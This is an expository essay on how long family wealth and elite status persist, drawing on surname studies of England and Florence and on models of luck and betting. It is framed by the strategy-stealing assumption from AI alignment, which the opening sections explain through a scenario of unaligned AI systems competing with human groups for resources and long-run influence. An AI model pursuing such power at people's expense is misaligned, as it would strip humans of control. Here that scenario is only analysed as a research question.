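# The historical persistence of wealth and elite shares, and whether groups keep their share when strategies can be copied

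## What it means for a group to keep its share

Economists, historians and sociologists have spent decades measuring how long wealth and social position last. They have asked whether the great-grandchildren of the rich are still rich, whether landed estates and industrial fortunes hold their place as an economy grows, and whether prosperous regions stay prosperous. Most of this work set out to study opportunity and inequality, but it also bears on a claim common in arguments about the long-run future, that a group that can copy its rivals' strategies will keep its share of whatever they are competing for.

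### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known version of the claim comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources or power whose use the holder can decide later. Flexibility matters because a rival may know exactly what it wants from the start, while people are still working out what they want and need to keep their options open.

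His example is a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI systems control 1%. Let the humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group competes as well as the AI does, then by symmetry every group ends with as much as the AI, and the humans together still have 99%. Nothing here requires the AI to be weak. It may find a brilliant way to grow, so long as the 99 groups can do the same thing. ("Stealing" just means copying; the word comes from a proof technique in the theory of board games.)

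Christiano takes the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, also an alignment researcher, who proved a version of it in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, n players each choose an action, and their choices determine how a total of 1 is divided among them. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions they swap payoffs, so no player has a built-in advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Taylor shows that if a coalition has at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows how its rivals will play, it can get at least (k−1)/k of the total in expectation.

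In the proof, the rivals make up at most 1/k of the players, so the large coalition can split into k−1 teams of the rivals' size, with perhaps a few players left over. Each team picks its actions at random from the same distribution that the rivals use. Counting the rivals, there are now k teams of equal size playing the same way, so by symmetry they all expect the same payoff. Since the payoffs cannot add up to more than 1, the rivals can expect at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's example.

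One limit on applying this result to history is that it protects only majorities. Taylor also describes a game in which everyone names a number from a long list and the players who named the most popular number divide the whole prize. A majority coalition can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Outsiders can only guess the number, so they get almost nothing. A single family, college or medium-sized country holds far less than half of the total, so it is always in the outsiders' position. It may be able to copy any rival of its own size and still lose nearly everything to a majority that acts together.

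The guarantee for majorities is also rougher than the 99% example suggests. A coalition with 60% of the players meets the theorem's condition only for k = 2, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the total. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that this guarantee can't be improved in general, because in some symmetric games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

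Taylor herself thought the main difficulty was the idea of copying. In the model, an action is the same whoever takes it, but in reality the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. If a landowner grows rich from the coal under his fields, a neighbour without coal can copy him only in a looser sense, by exploiting whatever his own land is good for. Taylor suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan, but admitted that it is not obvious how to infer this from a rival's behaviour.

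Christiano calls the assumption a good enough approximation, though not really true, and most of his post lists ways it could fail. He says the most obvious failure in the historical record is value drift, in which the people who control a group's resources come to want different things over the generations. The assumption can also fail when rivals can destroy part of the total as well as compete for it, which breaks the fixed-sum condition in Taylor's model.

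Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, suggested in the comments that the assumption works better as a goal, to be reached by removing the obstacles to copying. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise one might grant for the sake of an argument, and agreed that the goal could use its own name. Historical evidence is relevant to both readings. It gives some idea of how often the assumption has held without anyone working to make it hold, which matters if it is a premise, and of why it has failed, which matters more if it is a goal.

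### Share, rank and turnover

"The rich stay rich" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. A *share* is a holder's or group's fraction of a total, such as national wealth or world output. A *rank* is a position in an ordering, such as the richest family, the top tenth, or the third-largest economy. *Turnover* is the replacement of the people or families at the top, whether or not the top's share changes.

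Suppose a family owns 100 units of wealth in a country whose total is 1,000, and the next richest family owns 50. A century later, the first family owns 200, the second owns 150, and the total has reached 10,000. The first family has doubled its fortune and is still the richest in the country, but its share has fallen from 10% to 2%.

A group can also keep its share while losing rank. A family with 2% of national wealth at both dates drops from first place to fourth if three newcomers each build a fortune of 3% in between.

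A group's share of wealth can hold steady or change regardless of turnover among its members. Suppose the richest 1% of households own 40% of all wealth in both 1900 and 2000, but no family belongs to the group in both years. The top 1% would have kept its share even though every family in it had lost its place. Alternatively, the same families might make up the top 1% throughout while its share falls from 40% to 15%. A historian of families would call that an entrenched elite, while an economist studying wealth shares would call it a levelling.

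Christiano's assumption is about the share held by a particular group with particular aims. A constant share for "the top 1%" does not support it unless the group's membership is also stable. Even stable membership is not quite enough, because a family or foundation may later spend its money on purposes its founders would have disliked.

American income data show that rank and share can diverge in practice. In *Is the United States Still a Land of Opportunity?*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2014) used administrative earnings records and found that rank-based measures of mobility were extremely stable for the 1971–1993 birth cohorts. Income inequality rose over the same period, so children's chances of moving between ranks barely changed while incomes at high ranks grew relative to those at low ranks.

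A rank also depends on who else is being ranked. *Measuring Intergenerational Income Mobility* (Deutscher and Mazumder, 2023), a survey of the available measures, stresses that the choice of distribution in which people are ranked can affect the findings. A family can remain first in its county for three centuries while falling steadily in the national ranking. The survey also separates relative mobility, which compares children's positions with one another, from absolute mobility, which concerns how well children do in their own right, and finds that a region can score high on absolute mobility and low on relative mobility. Similarly, a family's wealth can grow in every generation while its share of total wealth shrinks.

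### How a share grows or shrinks

The arithmetic of shares is simple, but intuition handles it badly over long periods. If a holder's wealth grows at a rate h per year and the total grows at g, then each year

new share = old share × (1 + h) / (1 + g).

If the holder grows at rate h per year and the total grows at rate g, the holder's share after T years is its initial share times ((1 + h)/(1 + g)) to the power T. The share therefore depends on how fast the holder grows relative to the total.

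If a group's wealth grows by 2% a year in an economy that grows by 3%, then after 200 years the group is about 52 times richer, but the economy is about 369 times larger, so the group's share is about one seventh of what it was. The group loses just under 1% of its share each year, which is too little for anyone to notice in a single year, but it halves the share roughly every 71 years, or a little under three generations.

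A group's wealth grows at the rate of return it earns minus the share of its wealth that it spends, gives away and pays in tax. Two groups can therefore lose share at the same pace for different reasons. For example, one group might earn 5% a year and spend 3% of its capital on houses and daughters' dowries, while another spends nothing but earns only 2% because the investments that pay 5% are closed to it. Both grow at 2%. The first group could have kept its share by spending less, but the second may have had no way to keep its share.

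A group keeps its share of total wealth if its wealth grows at the average rate. That average is weighted by wealth, so over time it moves towards the growth rate of whoever grows fastest. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, gives the example of an investor with 100 dollars who loses half of it to a rival firm. The investor doubles her money every year, and the rival triples its money. They start level, but after one year the rival has 60% of their combined wealth, and after ten years it has about 98%, even though the investor's 50 dollars have grown to more than 50,000. Over a long enough period, a group must therefore match the best performer to keep its share, and most groups will be able to do that only if they can copy what the best performer does.

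### Two measures of family persistence

Research on families rarely reports shares directly. It usually reports one of two numbers, and neither translates into a share without further information.

The *intergenerational elasticity* is the percentage difference in descendants' income or wealth associated with a one per cent difference in their ancestors'. Researchers estimate it by regressing the logarithm of children's income on the logarithm of parents' income; the slope is the elasticity. Winship (2022), in *Economic Mobility in America Part 3*, gives the flavour of it: with an elasticity of 0.21, his estimate for American men in 1981, a gap of 10 percentage points between two sons in childhood typically narrowed to about 2 points by adulthood. (For 2014 he estimated 0.26 and a remaining gap of 2.5 points, but the difference between the two years was too small for him to rule out that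 nothing had changed.)

The elasticity equals the correlation between parents' and children's log incomes multiplied by the ratio of the children's spread to the parents' spread. If the correlation is 0.4 and inequality is the same in both generations, the elasticity is 0.4. If the children's log incomes are a quarter more spread out than their parents', the elasticity rises to 0.5, even though the correlation hasn't changed. In *Approaches to Measuring Economic Mobility* (2020), the economist Bhashkar Mazumder therefore describes the elasticity as capturing persistence "inclusive of inequality".

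McGee (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Economic Mobility*, splits any change in a mobility measure into a part due to the link between parents' and children's ranks and a part due to the shape of the income distribution. For measures based on ranks, the second part is always zero, because the top tenth always contains one tenth of the population. In American data for the twentieth century, the rank-based measures move together, while the intergenerational elasticity diverges from them as inequality rises. On his reading, the link between parents' and children's ranks kept weakening after 1950, but the elasticity didn't show this because inequality was growing.

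The *persistence rate* is the fraction of a family's distance from the average that remains after one generation. *The inheritance of social status* (Clark, 2023) estimates it at about 0.79 for several measures of status in England between 1600 and 2022. At that rate, a family 10 points above the average has descendants 7.9 points above it in the next generation and about 3.1 points above it after five. This rate is much higher than Winship's elasticity, but the two measure different things. Winship compares sons' childhood circumstances with their adult outcomes, while Clark measures how quickly the resemblance between relatives fades from siblings to fourth cousins. Clark also treats any single indicator, such as occupation or house value, as an imperfect measure of a family's underlying status.

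A group can lose most of its share even when the persistence rate is high. Clark finds rates of 0.84 to 0.86 for wealth at death. If a rate of 0.84 applies to the logarithm of wealth, a family with eight times the average fortune would have a little under six times the average after one generation and about 2.4 times after five. If the number of families stayed the same, the family would by then have lost about 70% of its original share.

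Population growth also reduces a family's share, which is its multiple of average wealth divided by the number of families. If a family passes everything to one heir in each generation and always has exactly five times the average wealth, its persistence rate is 1, the highest possible without pulling further ahead of the average. But if the number of families quadruples over the same period, the family's share falls to a quarter of what it was.

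### Three questions for each case

The strategy-stealing assumption is that an equally good strategy exists for a group of similar size. An elite may lose share because it ignored such a strategy, so its loss is not necessarily evidence against the assumption. An elite may also keep its share by barring rivals from competing. If anything, this counts against the assumption, because it shows that strategies can be kept from others.

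To interpret any historical case, we therefore first need to know what the researchers measured: a share, a rank, the survival of particular families, or one of the family-persistence statistics. We also need to know whether they measured it in wealth, occupation or something else. Wealth is probably the closest measure of flexible influence in the archives, but an estate that its owner is not allowed to sell is less flexible than the same sum in company shares, and an occupational title is an even less direct measure.

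Groups that lost ground may not have been able to copy the winning strategy. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes two obstacles to copying, using hedge funds as an example. A fund may not know what its competitor is doing, because the competitor keeps its methods secret, or it may know but lack the engineers to do the same. Historical losers could have faced either obstacle, as well as the one that troubled Taylor, a strategy that works only from the winner's position.

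A group may also lose its share because it fails to use a strategy that was open to it. Christiano raised this possibility in the discussion of his post, where he worried about people who have the means to compete but give their resources away to something that seemed a good idea at the time. Such a loss doesn't contradict the assumption as a claim about which strategies exist, but it weakens a forecast that the group will keep its share, because the forecast also depends on the group using those strategies.

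## What happens to fortunes when everyone follows the same strategy

A family can lose most of its share of wealth even when no rival has a better strategy, and knowing how much it would lose this way helps in judging the historical cases. If every holder of wealth follows the same strategy, changes in their shares depend mainly on whether they also have the same luck.

### Everyone owns the market

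In the simplest case, every holder owns a slice of the whole market and spends the same fraction of it each year. If the market returns 5% and everyone spends 2%, every fortune grows by 3%, and so does the total, so each holder's share of the total stays the same. A crash that halves the market halves every fortune and doesn't change anyone's share.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell describes when inequality would stabilize in an economy where machines do all the work. Everyone must face the same tax rate, save at the same rate and earn the same return, and there must be no shocks to anyone's wealth. Inequality then settles at a fixed level, which may be very high. If some people persistently save more than others, their wealth grows faster than everyone else's.

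### Everyone has their own luck

If each holder owns a particular farm, ship or firm, everyone still follows the same strategy, but each holder bears idiosyncratic risk. These are gains and losses that affect one holder and not the market as a whole.

Suppose four merchants start with 100 each, and every year each merchant's wealth is equally likely to rise or fall by half. After two years the equally likely outcomes are 225, 75, 75 and 25. If each merchant gets one of these, the total is still 400, but the luckiest merchant has 56% of it and the other three are poorer than when they started. The differences come only from luck, since all four faced the same odds and each had an expected share of a quarter at the start.

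This happens because gains and losses multiply. A gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% turns 100 into 96, which is a loss of about 2% a year even though the average return was zero. Over long periods it is easier to work with the logarithm of wealth, which turns the multiplication into addition. Let μ be the growth rate of average wealth and σ the standard deviation of a holder's yearly returns, with luck independent from year to year. After T years, the logarithm of a holder's wealth relative to its starting value follows a bell curve with its centre at (μ − σ²/2)T and a standard deviation of σ√T. The σ²/2 is the 2% from the example, since 0.2²/2 = 0.02. Average wealth has grown by a factor of exp(μT), while median wealth has grown only by exp((μ − σ²/2)T), so

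median wealth / mean wealth = exp(−σ²T/2).

With σ = 20% and T = 100 years, the exponent is −2 and the median is about 13.5% of the mean. If everyone started equal, the median holder has therefore lost about 86% of their share in a century. The same bell curve implies that only about 16% of holders have kept or increased their share, the richest 1% own about 37% of all wealth, and the poorer half own about 2%.

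The growth rate μ cancels out of the ratio, so wealth concentrates at the same speed in a booming economy and a stagnant one. Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) make this point in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* about a model of entrepreneurs who keep their capital in their own businesses. Wealth still concentrated when they added booms and recessions to their simulations, and it concentrated faster when they made success in one year increase the chance of success in the next.

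### How far luck can go

In *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2014) studied a model in which households live forever and have the same wages, patience and attitude to risk. Each household can invest in a safe asset and in its own risky asset, whose risk it cannot share. All the risky assets have the same expected return. Fernholz and Fernholz proved that the single richest household's share of total wealth, averaged over time, tends to 100% with probability one.

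The proof compares the growth of total wealth with that of a typical household's wealth. While wealth is spread over many households, good and bad luck largely cancel in the total, so it grows faster than a typical household's wealth does. But the total is never more than the number of households times the wealth of the richest, and over a long enough period even the richest household's wealth grows only at the typical rate. The total's extra growth must therefore disappear eventually, which happens only if one household comes to own nearly everything.

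Even in this extreme case, another household always overtakes the richest one eventually, although the time between changes can grow longer and longer. At each change, the top share falls to half or less.

How fast wealth concentrates depends heavily on risk. Fernholz and Fernholz simulated a million households that start with equal wealth. When the standard deviation of household wealth growth was 20% a year, the top 1% held more than a third of all wealth within a century, in line with the 37% above, and practically all of it within 600 years. At 10%, the top 1% took about 300 years to reach a third. At 5%, they held just under a quarter after 1,000 years. The 10% case, their benchmark, corresponds to households putting half of their total wealth (counting future wages) in a risky asset with a standard deviation of 20%. The worked example with σ = 20% therefore describes someone with everything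 in one such asset.

Fernholz and Fernholz offer their model as a benchmark that leaves out any force that would make large fortunes grow proportionally more slowly than small ones, such as progressive taxes. With such a force, wealth can settle into a stable pattern. Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu proved in *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk* (2015) that, under fairly general conditions, an economy with idiosyncratic investment risk has a single long-run distribution of wealth, with a fat tail of very large fortunes. In Fernholz's *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth* (2016), where households have finite lives, the level of inequality depends only on investment risk, which raises it, and the tendency of fortunes to return towards the average, which lowers it.

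### Which strategy wins

When holders follow different strategies, the one with the highest expected wealth is often a bad one to copy. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler whose inside information is usually right. Suppose it is right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which after 20 bets is about 38 times the starting sum. But losing any bet leaves the gambler broke, so that average comes entirely from a roughly 1 in 27,000 chance of winning all 20 and ending with about a million times the starting sum.

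Kelly's gambler instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means betting 20% of his capital each time. His wealth then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Kelly showed that, with probability one, this gambler will eventually get ahead of a gambler who always bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. This is because logarithms of returns add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. The result doesn't depend on how much the gambler values money.

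In a market, the traders' own bets set the prices, so the odds are not fixed. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give an example with two possible outcomes, A and B, and two assets, each of which pays only if its outcome occurs. All traders reinvest the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the assets according to their beliefs, so someone who thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% into the asset that pays on A. Suppose the true chance is 50%, and one trader believes this while another believes 60%. If they start with equal wealth and each outcome occurs 50 times in 100 periods, the first trader ends with nearly nine tenths of their combined wealth, and in the long run gets all of it.

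The result depends on both traders saving at the same rate. If the mistaken trader reinvested 97% of his wealth each period and the other only 95%, the mistaken one would come out slightly ahead. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) explain that when traders choose their own saving rates and can insure against every outcome, survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. When they can't insure against everything, better-informed traders may even disappear. For example, if optimists push up the price of an asset, sensible traders may consume more and save less, so their wealth dwindles.

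Kelly's rule is easy to copy. *Dreamtime Finance*, an essay on long-run investing, gives the example of someone who expects land to make up 30% of world wealth in the distant future and so puts 30% of their investments into land today, whatever its current price. If everyone had the same correct beliefs and followed the rule, they would all hold the same portfolio, and shares would stay fixed as in the first case. Copying a good rule therefore preserves shares when the copier can buy the same assets, but not when each holder is stuck with a separate farm or firm.

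Copying also has to be quick. Blume and Easley leave copying out of their models, but they point out that in a small, slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade. They suggest that learning may be much slower than trading in developed financial markets. The trader who believed 60% loses about half of his wealth relative to his rival in 35 periods of average luck. If he then corrects his belief, he stops falling behind but doesn't recover what he lost.

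### Heirs, marriages and extinct families

Dividing estates among heirs doesn't change the ratio between rich and poor fortunes if rich and poor families have the same number of heirs. For example, estates of 1,000 and 100 become two of 500 and two of 50. In their simulations, Fargione and colleagues split each estate between two heirs every 80 years on average, and this made no significant difference to how quickly wealth became concentrated.

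Fernholz and Fernholz give a more general condition, that the rich pass on a smaller percentage of their wealth than the poor. The overall level, whether 99% or 1%, doesn't matter. Wages can also have a levelling effect, because expected earnings of 50 would double an inheritance of 50 but add only 1% to one of 5,000. In Fernholz and Fernholz's model with bequests, wages stabilise the distribution only if parents' desire to leave money is weak enough. Otherwise, fortunes grow until wages hardly matter. Vilks, in *On the Role of Luck for the Concentration of Capital*, simulated a model with successive generations and found that capital can become more concentrated even when the economy grows faster than the average return on capital.

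Whom heirs marry affects the persistence of a fortune more than how the estate is divided. Suppose a couple has 100 in a country where the average couple has 10, and later wealth is scaled so that the average stays at 10. Every couple has two children and divides its estate equally, so each child of the rich couple inherits 50. If each marries someone with an average inheritance of 5, the new couples have 55. The grandchildren's households have 32.5 and the great-grandchildren's about 21. The distance from the average halves in each generation, which is a persistence rate of 0.5. If the children in each generation instead marry heirs as rich as themselves, every couple in the family has 100 and the persistence rate is 1, even though nobody has invested any better than in the first case.

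In the first version, the family still holds the original 100, divided equally among eight great-grandchildren with 12.5 each. The family has kept its share, but none of its members is as rich as the founders. Fernholz and Hagler (2024) faced this issue in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, which tracked the richest American families. Seven children and grandchildren of Forrest Mars Sr., who ran the Mars confectionery company, appeared on the Forbes list at various times, so Fernholz and Hagler calculated both the family's total wealth and its wealth per listed member.

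Primogeniture, which gives the estate to the eldest son, keeps the head of the family at the same rank, while the younger children drop in rank immediately. It doesn't increase the family's total wealth, and it means one heir's bad luck can wipe out the whole fortune, whereas eight cousins with separate investments are unlikely to all go bankrupt together.

Families can also die out. Imagine 100 landowning families with 1,000 acres each, in which men have one surviving son on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution. After five generations, about 73 of the 100 male lines will have ended. If their daughters marry into the remaining families and bring the land with them, the remaining 27 or so families will own all 100,000 acres, an average of about 3,700 each. The landowners as a class will have kept their original share, while the surviving families will have almost quadrupled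 their holdings by chance.

### Groups that pool their risk

A group can also keep its share while most of its members lose theirs when families survive but have different luck. Suppose 10,000 equally rich families together own a tenth of a country's wealth, each in a separate business with σ = 20%, and the rest of the country invests in the same way. After a century, about 8,400 of them will have lost share. The group will probably still own close to a tenth, because the standard deviation of its total wealth is only about 7% of the expected value. For a group of 100 families the figure is about 73%, so the whole group could plausibly lose a third of its share or more through luck alone.

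If the families pool their businesses at the start and each takes an equal part, nearly all of them keep their share. Pooling also helps the group last longer. Fargione and colleagues write that an economy with many independent lines of capital will most likely grow at close to the average rate, but that its likely growth falls once most of the wealth depends on a few people's returns. A group that never pools also has lower likely growth if its wealth gradually gathers in a few hands.

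Owners may refuse to pool even when they can. Fargione and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs keep their money in their own firms because they trust their own abilities or want to stay in control. Pooling would also remove each family's chance of being among the 16% who gain. In other periods pooling may have been impossible, because a family could not easily exchange part of an estate for small stakes in thousands of others.

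Pooling protects a group only against risks that differ between its members. If all 10,000 families own wheat land, a fall in the price of wheat hurts them all at once. Individual bad luck mostly averages out across a large class, so it is a poor explanation when the class loses most of its share. It can easily explain the decline of a single dynasty, because at this level of risk about five families in six would lose share over a century even if no rival had a better strategy.

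## Surname evidence on how long family status lasts

How quickly families have lost status is hard to measure because few archives link people to their grandparents, let alone to ancestors who lived 500 years earlier. Surnames can partly substitute for these missing records. English children have mostly inherited their surnames since the Middle Ages, and most Italians began to adopt hereditary surnames in the 15th century, so people who share a rare surname today probably share ancestors.

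### From a list of names to a persistence rate

Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, used surnames to follow families through the student lists of Oxford and Cambridge. They chose surnames that once had high status. For the modern period, these were surnames that appeared among the students of 1800–1829 and had no more than 500 holders in the 1881 census. For each later 30-year generation, they divided the surnames' share of students by their share of the population. They call the result relative representation, and it is 1 for an average surname. In 1860–1889 the chosen surnames made up 8.2% of students with English surnames but 1.15% of the population, so their relative representation was about 7.

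To turn this number into an average level of status, Clark and Cummins assume that status follows a bell curve, that the two universities take the people at the top of it, and that status varies as much among people with elite surnames as among everyone else. About 0.53% of the eligible population attended in 1860–1889, so a group that attended at seven times that rate must have had an average status about 0.76 standard deviations above the population's. One generation later, the group's relative representation was 4.7, which implies an average of 0.58. Dividing 0.58 by 0.76 gives a persistence rate of 0.76 for that generation. Clark and Cummins then find the single rate that best fits all the generations together.

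Surname studies average over many people because an individual's education depends partly on luck, such as having a good tutor or falling ill before an exam. One model treats each person's education as the sum of the family's underlying status and a random element. If the random element accounts for half of the variation in education and underlying status persists at 0.75, the correlation between parents' and children's education is 0.375. In a large surname group, good and bad luck roughly cancel, so the group's average education falls at about the same rate as its underlying status.

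### Oxford and Cambridge since 1170

Clark and Cummins applied the method to several sets of surnames. The Norman set comes from landholders in the Domesday Book, the 1086 survey of England. Another set comes from official inquiries into the estates of wealthy landholders who died between 1236 and 1299. A third consists of surnames taken from places, with endings such as "-ton" and "-ham". The first people to bear these names were often merchants, attorneys or priests.

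| Surnames | Measure and period | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Norman landholders | University attendance, Middle Ages to 2012 | 0.93 |
| Wealthy landholders who died 1236–1299 | University attendance, 1230–2012 | 0.90 |
| Place-name surnames | University attendance, 1290–2012 | 0.83 |
| Rare surnames of students in 1800–1829 | University attendance, 1830–2012 | 0.73 |
| The same rare surnames | Having an estate that went through probate, 1830–1966 | 0.78 |
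| Surnames absent from the universities in 1800–1829 | University attendance, 1830–2012 | 0.64 |

The surnames of the 13th-century landholders were about 30 times as common at the universities as in the population in 1230–1259, and they were still detectably over-represented in 1980–2009. The last row of the table covers low-status surnames. They were fairly common, with 2,001 to 5,000 holders in 1881, so the absence of every holder from the student lists suggests low average status. They had about a third of the expected number of students in 1830–1859 and 94% of it by 2010–2012. On these figures, families at the bottom moved toward the average somewhat faster than families at the top.

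The two highest rates are probably too high. Norman surnames held their share of the population better after 1880 than Clark and Cummins expected of an elite group, and they suspect that rising families adopted these surnames for their prestige. They trust the place-name surnames more, and conclude that the persistence rate was about 0.83 before 1800 and 0.73 afterwards. They call this a modest improvement in mobility, and in their abstract they describe the correlation as constant over centuries. But the difference compounds over time. After ten generations, a rate of 0.83 leaves about 16% of a family's original distance from the average, while a rate of 0.73 leaves about 4%.

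Clark and Cummins have stronger evidence that persistence did not fall within the modern period. Oxford's entrance exam included Latin until 1940, and nine schools supplied 28% of its students between 1900 and 1913. State support for secondary and university education grew greatly from 1920 to the 1980s, which should have let other families copy an educational strategy that had been open to few. Yet a single persistence rate fits the whole period from 1830 to 2012 very closely. The rates for individual generations vary more. The rate falls to 0.60 in 1950–1979, returns to 0.72, and then exceeds 1 because the old surnames' representation rose slightly in 2010–2012. By then the group was so close to average that small errors could greatly change the estimated rate, so the data could hide a moderate change after 1950.

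These families' share of university places fell despite their high persistence rate. The rare surnames had 11.9% of the places that went to students with English surnames in 1830–1859, and 1.4% in 2010–2012. Their share of the population also fell, but only from 1.18% to 0.86%. The paper's estimates of student numbers imply that the group sent roughly 2,900 students in 1830–1859 and roughly 3,300 in 1980–2009, while the total number of places that went to students with English surnames grew about tenfold.

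To test whether high persistence was limited to Oxford and Cambridge, which might have preferred old families, or to the very top of society, Clark and Cummins looked at who left an estate large enough to require probate, the legal process for settling a dead person's property. This much less exclusive group grew from 15% of adults who died in 1858–1889 to 47% in 1950–1966. Its persistence rate was 0.78, slightly higher than for university attendance.

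Clark's book *The Son Also Rises* (2014) extended the method to other countries, including Sweden and China. According to *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness. An Interdisciplinary Research Review on Social Inequality*, he proposed a "universal constant" of about 0.75, with few exceptions. Sweden and China are demanding tests, Sweden because its mobility is high on conventional measures and China because its institutions differed so much from England's.

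### Florence in 1427 and 2011

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared a 1427 survey of property in Florence, taken for a new tax, with the city's tax records for 2011. The survey covers about 10,000 households with 1,900 surnames and gives each household head's occupation, assets and age. It does not give earnings, so they used estimates based on occupation and skill. For 2011, privacy rules limited them to averages for each surname with more than five taxpayers.

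Barone and Mocetti treat everyone with a given surname in 2011 as a "pseudo-descendant" of the people who had it in 1427, because they have no family tree linking the two lists. They estimate each surname's average log earnings in 1427, then regress its average log earnings in 2011 on that estimate. They do the same for wealth, which for 2011 is property wealth estimated from real estate income. They matched about 800 surnames, held by 52,000 taxpayers, or around a quarter of the Italian taxpayers in the city.

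Florence suits this method better than most places. Italy has a great many surnames, and the ten most common cover only about 1% of the population. The surnames in the study are also nearly six times as common in Florence as in Italy as a whole, so a person with one of them is less likely to come from an unrelated family elsewhere.

The earnings elasticity is about 0.04. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than those whose ancestors were at the 10th. The wealth elasticity is lower, between 0.02 and 0.03, but the same comparison gives a 12% difference in wealth because fortunes in 1427 were much more unequal than earnings. Among descendants of the richest third, 37% are in the richest third today and 28% are in the poorest. Among descendants of the poorest third, 42% are still in the poorest. If ancestry made no difference, each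 figure would be about 33%.

Families also had a weak tendency to stay in some elite occupations. Barone and Mocetti found that people were more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if their surname had been more common in the same occupation in 1427. They found no clear effect for doctors and pharmacists. If every ancestor with a given surname had been a lawyer, someone with that surname today would be roughly 0.4 percentage points more likely to be a lawyer. The average chance of being a lawyer is 0.6%.

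The researchers listed the surnames with the highest and lowest earnings in 2011, and the lists show the limits of this persistence. The top five all had above-median earnings and wealth in 1427. The highest-earning surname belonged then to members of the shoemakers' guild who were near the top of the earnings distribution. But the lowest-earning surname also belonged to members of the shoemakers' guild, and the second-lowest belonged to medical doctors whose earnings were at the 84th percentile.

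Several checks suggest that the link is real. Barone and Mocetti shuffled the surnames among the 2011 taxpayers a million times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced an elasticity as large as the actual estimate. When they gave more weight to rare surnames, which identify family links more reliably, the earnings elasticity rose to 0.069.

A more serious worry is that over half of the 1427 surnames have no match in 2011, because families died out, moved away or had surnames too rare to be reported under privacy rules. People with the missing surnames had lower average earnings in 1427, but similar average wealth, and included more merchants. As a test, Barone and Mocetti assumed that ancestry had no effect on the missing families' descendants. The elasticity then fell to 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth. The earnings figure is only weakly distinguishable from zero, which leaves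 room for doubt, although the assumption is deliberately harsh.

### What an elasticity of 0.04 means

If one ancestor earned ten times as much as another in 1427, an elasticity of 0.04 implies that the first one's descendants earn about 10% more today (10^0.04 ≈ 1.10). If a family earned ten times the average in 1427 and its numbers then grew in line with the population, its members would now earn about 10% more than average, and its share of total earnings would have fallen by 89%.

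The effect on rank is similarly small. The correlation between a surname's earnings rank in Florence in 1427 and in 2011 is about 0.09, so a surname that started 80 percentile points above another would now be about 7 points above it. Ancestors' earnings explain less than 1% of the variation in average earnings between surnames in 2011. Earnings vary even more between individuals, so the 1427 ranking, though still detectable, is almost useless for predicting one person's income.

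The result is surprising because a conventional estimate implies that the ranking would have disappeared quickly. Barone and Mocetti put the elasticity between parents and children in present-day Italy at about 0.5. If it had been 0.5 for 19 generations, a tenfold advantage in 1427 would have shrunk to about 0.0004% by 2011. An elasticity of 0.04 after 20 generations instead requires families to have kept an average of about 85% of their advantage in each generation, since 0.85^20 is about 0.04.

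The persistence rate of 0.85 per generation is less sensitive to errors than the elasticity over 20 generations, because a large error in the elasticity corresponds to a small error in the rate. Even the most pessimistic earnings elasticity, 0.016, implies a rate of 0.81, and the figure of 0.069 for rare surnames implies 0.87.

The elasticity may also have varied widely around this average. Barone and Mocetti calculate that if it fell smoothly during the 20th century to its present level of 0.5, it must have been about 0.91 before then. They find that surnames accounted for more of the differences in income in 1427 than in 2005, which suggests that Florence used to be less mobile, although the two data sets are not fully comparable. They also consider a model in which grandparents directly affect their grandchildren, one third as strongly as parents do. In that model, a constant parent–child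 elasticity of about 0.61 would be enough to explain the persistence they found.

### Whether surname averages exaggerate persistence

Rates of 0.75 to 0.85 are much higher than most estimates that compare parents with their own children. One explanation, which Barone and Mocetti attribute to Chetty and colleagues, is that Clark's distinctive surnames measure how quickly ethnic or racial groups converge. If a surname is common mainly in a poor minority, discrimination may keep its bearers below average for generations, even while individual families in the minority rise and fall quickly.

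Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, give a more general account. Income depends on many things that parents pass on, such as skills, property and location, and some last longer than others. Suppose four fifths of the variation in income comes from skills, which persist at a rate of 0.4, and one fifth comes from location, which persists at 0.9. The correlation between parents and children is then 0.5. After five generations it is about 0.13, whereas halving it each generation would give 0.03. Nearly all of it then comes from location, so from that point it falls by only about 13% per generation.

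People with the same surname are mostly distant relatives, so they tend to share the influences that persist longest. Del Pizzo and colleagues argue that surname estimates therefore put more weight on those influences. Other indirect methods do the same. In Swedish data, predicting parents' income from the region where they lived gave a persistence estimate twice as large as the direct one, while predicting it from their occupation gave one only 25% higher. On this view, a parent–child correlation of 0.5 and a surname estimate of 0.8 can both be correct. The parent–child correlation is better for predicting a child's income, and the surname estimate is better for predicting how much of a family's advantage will remain after centuries.

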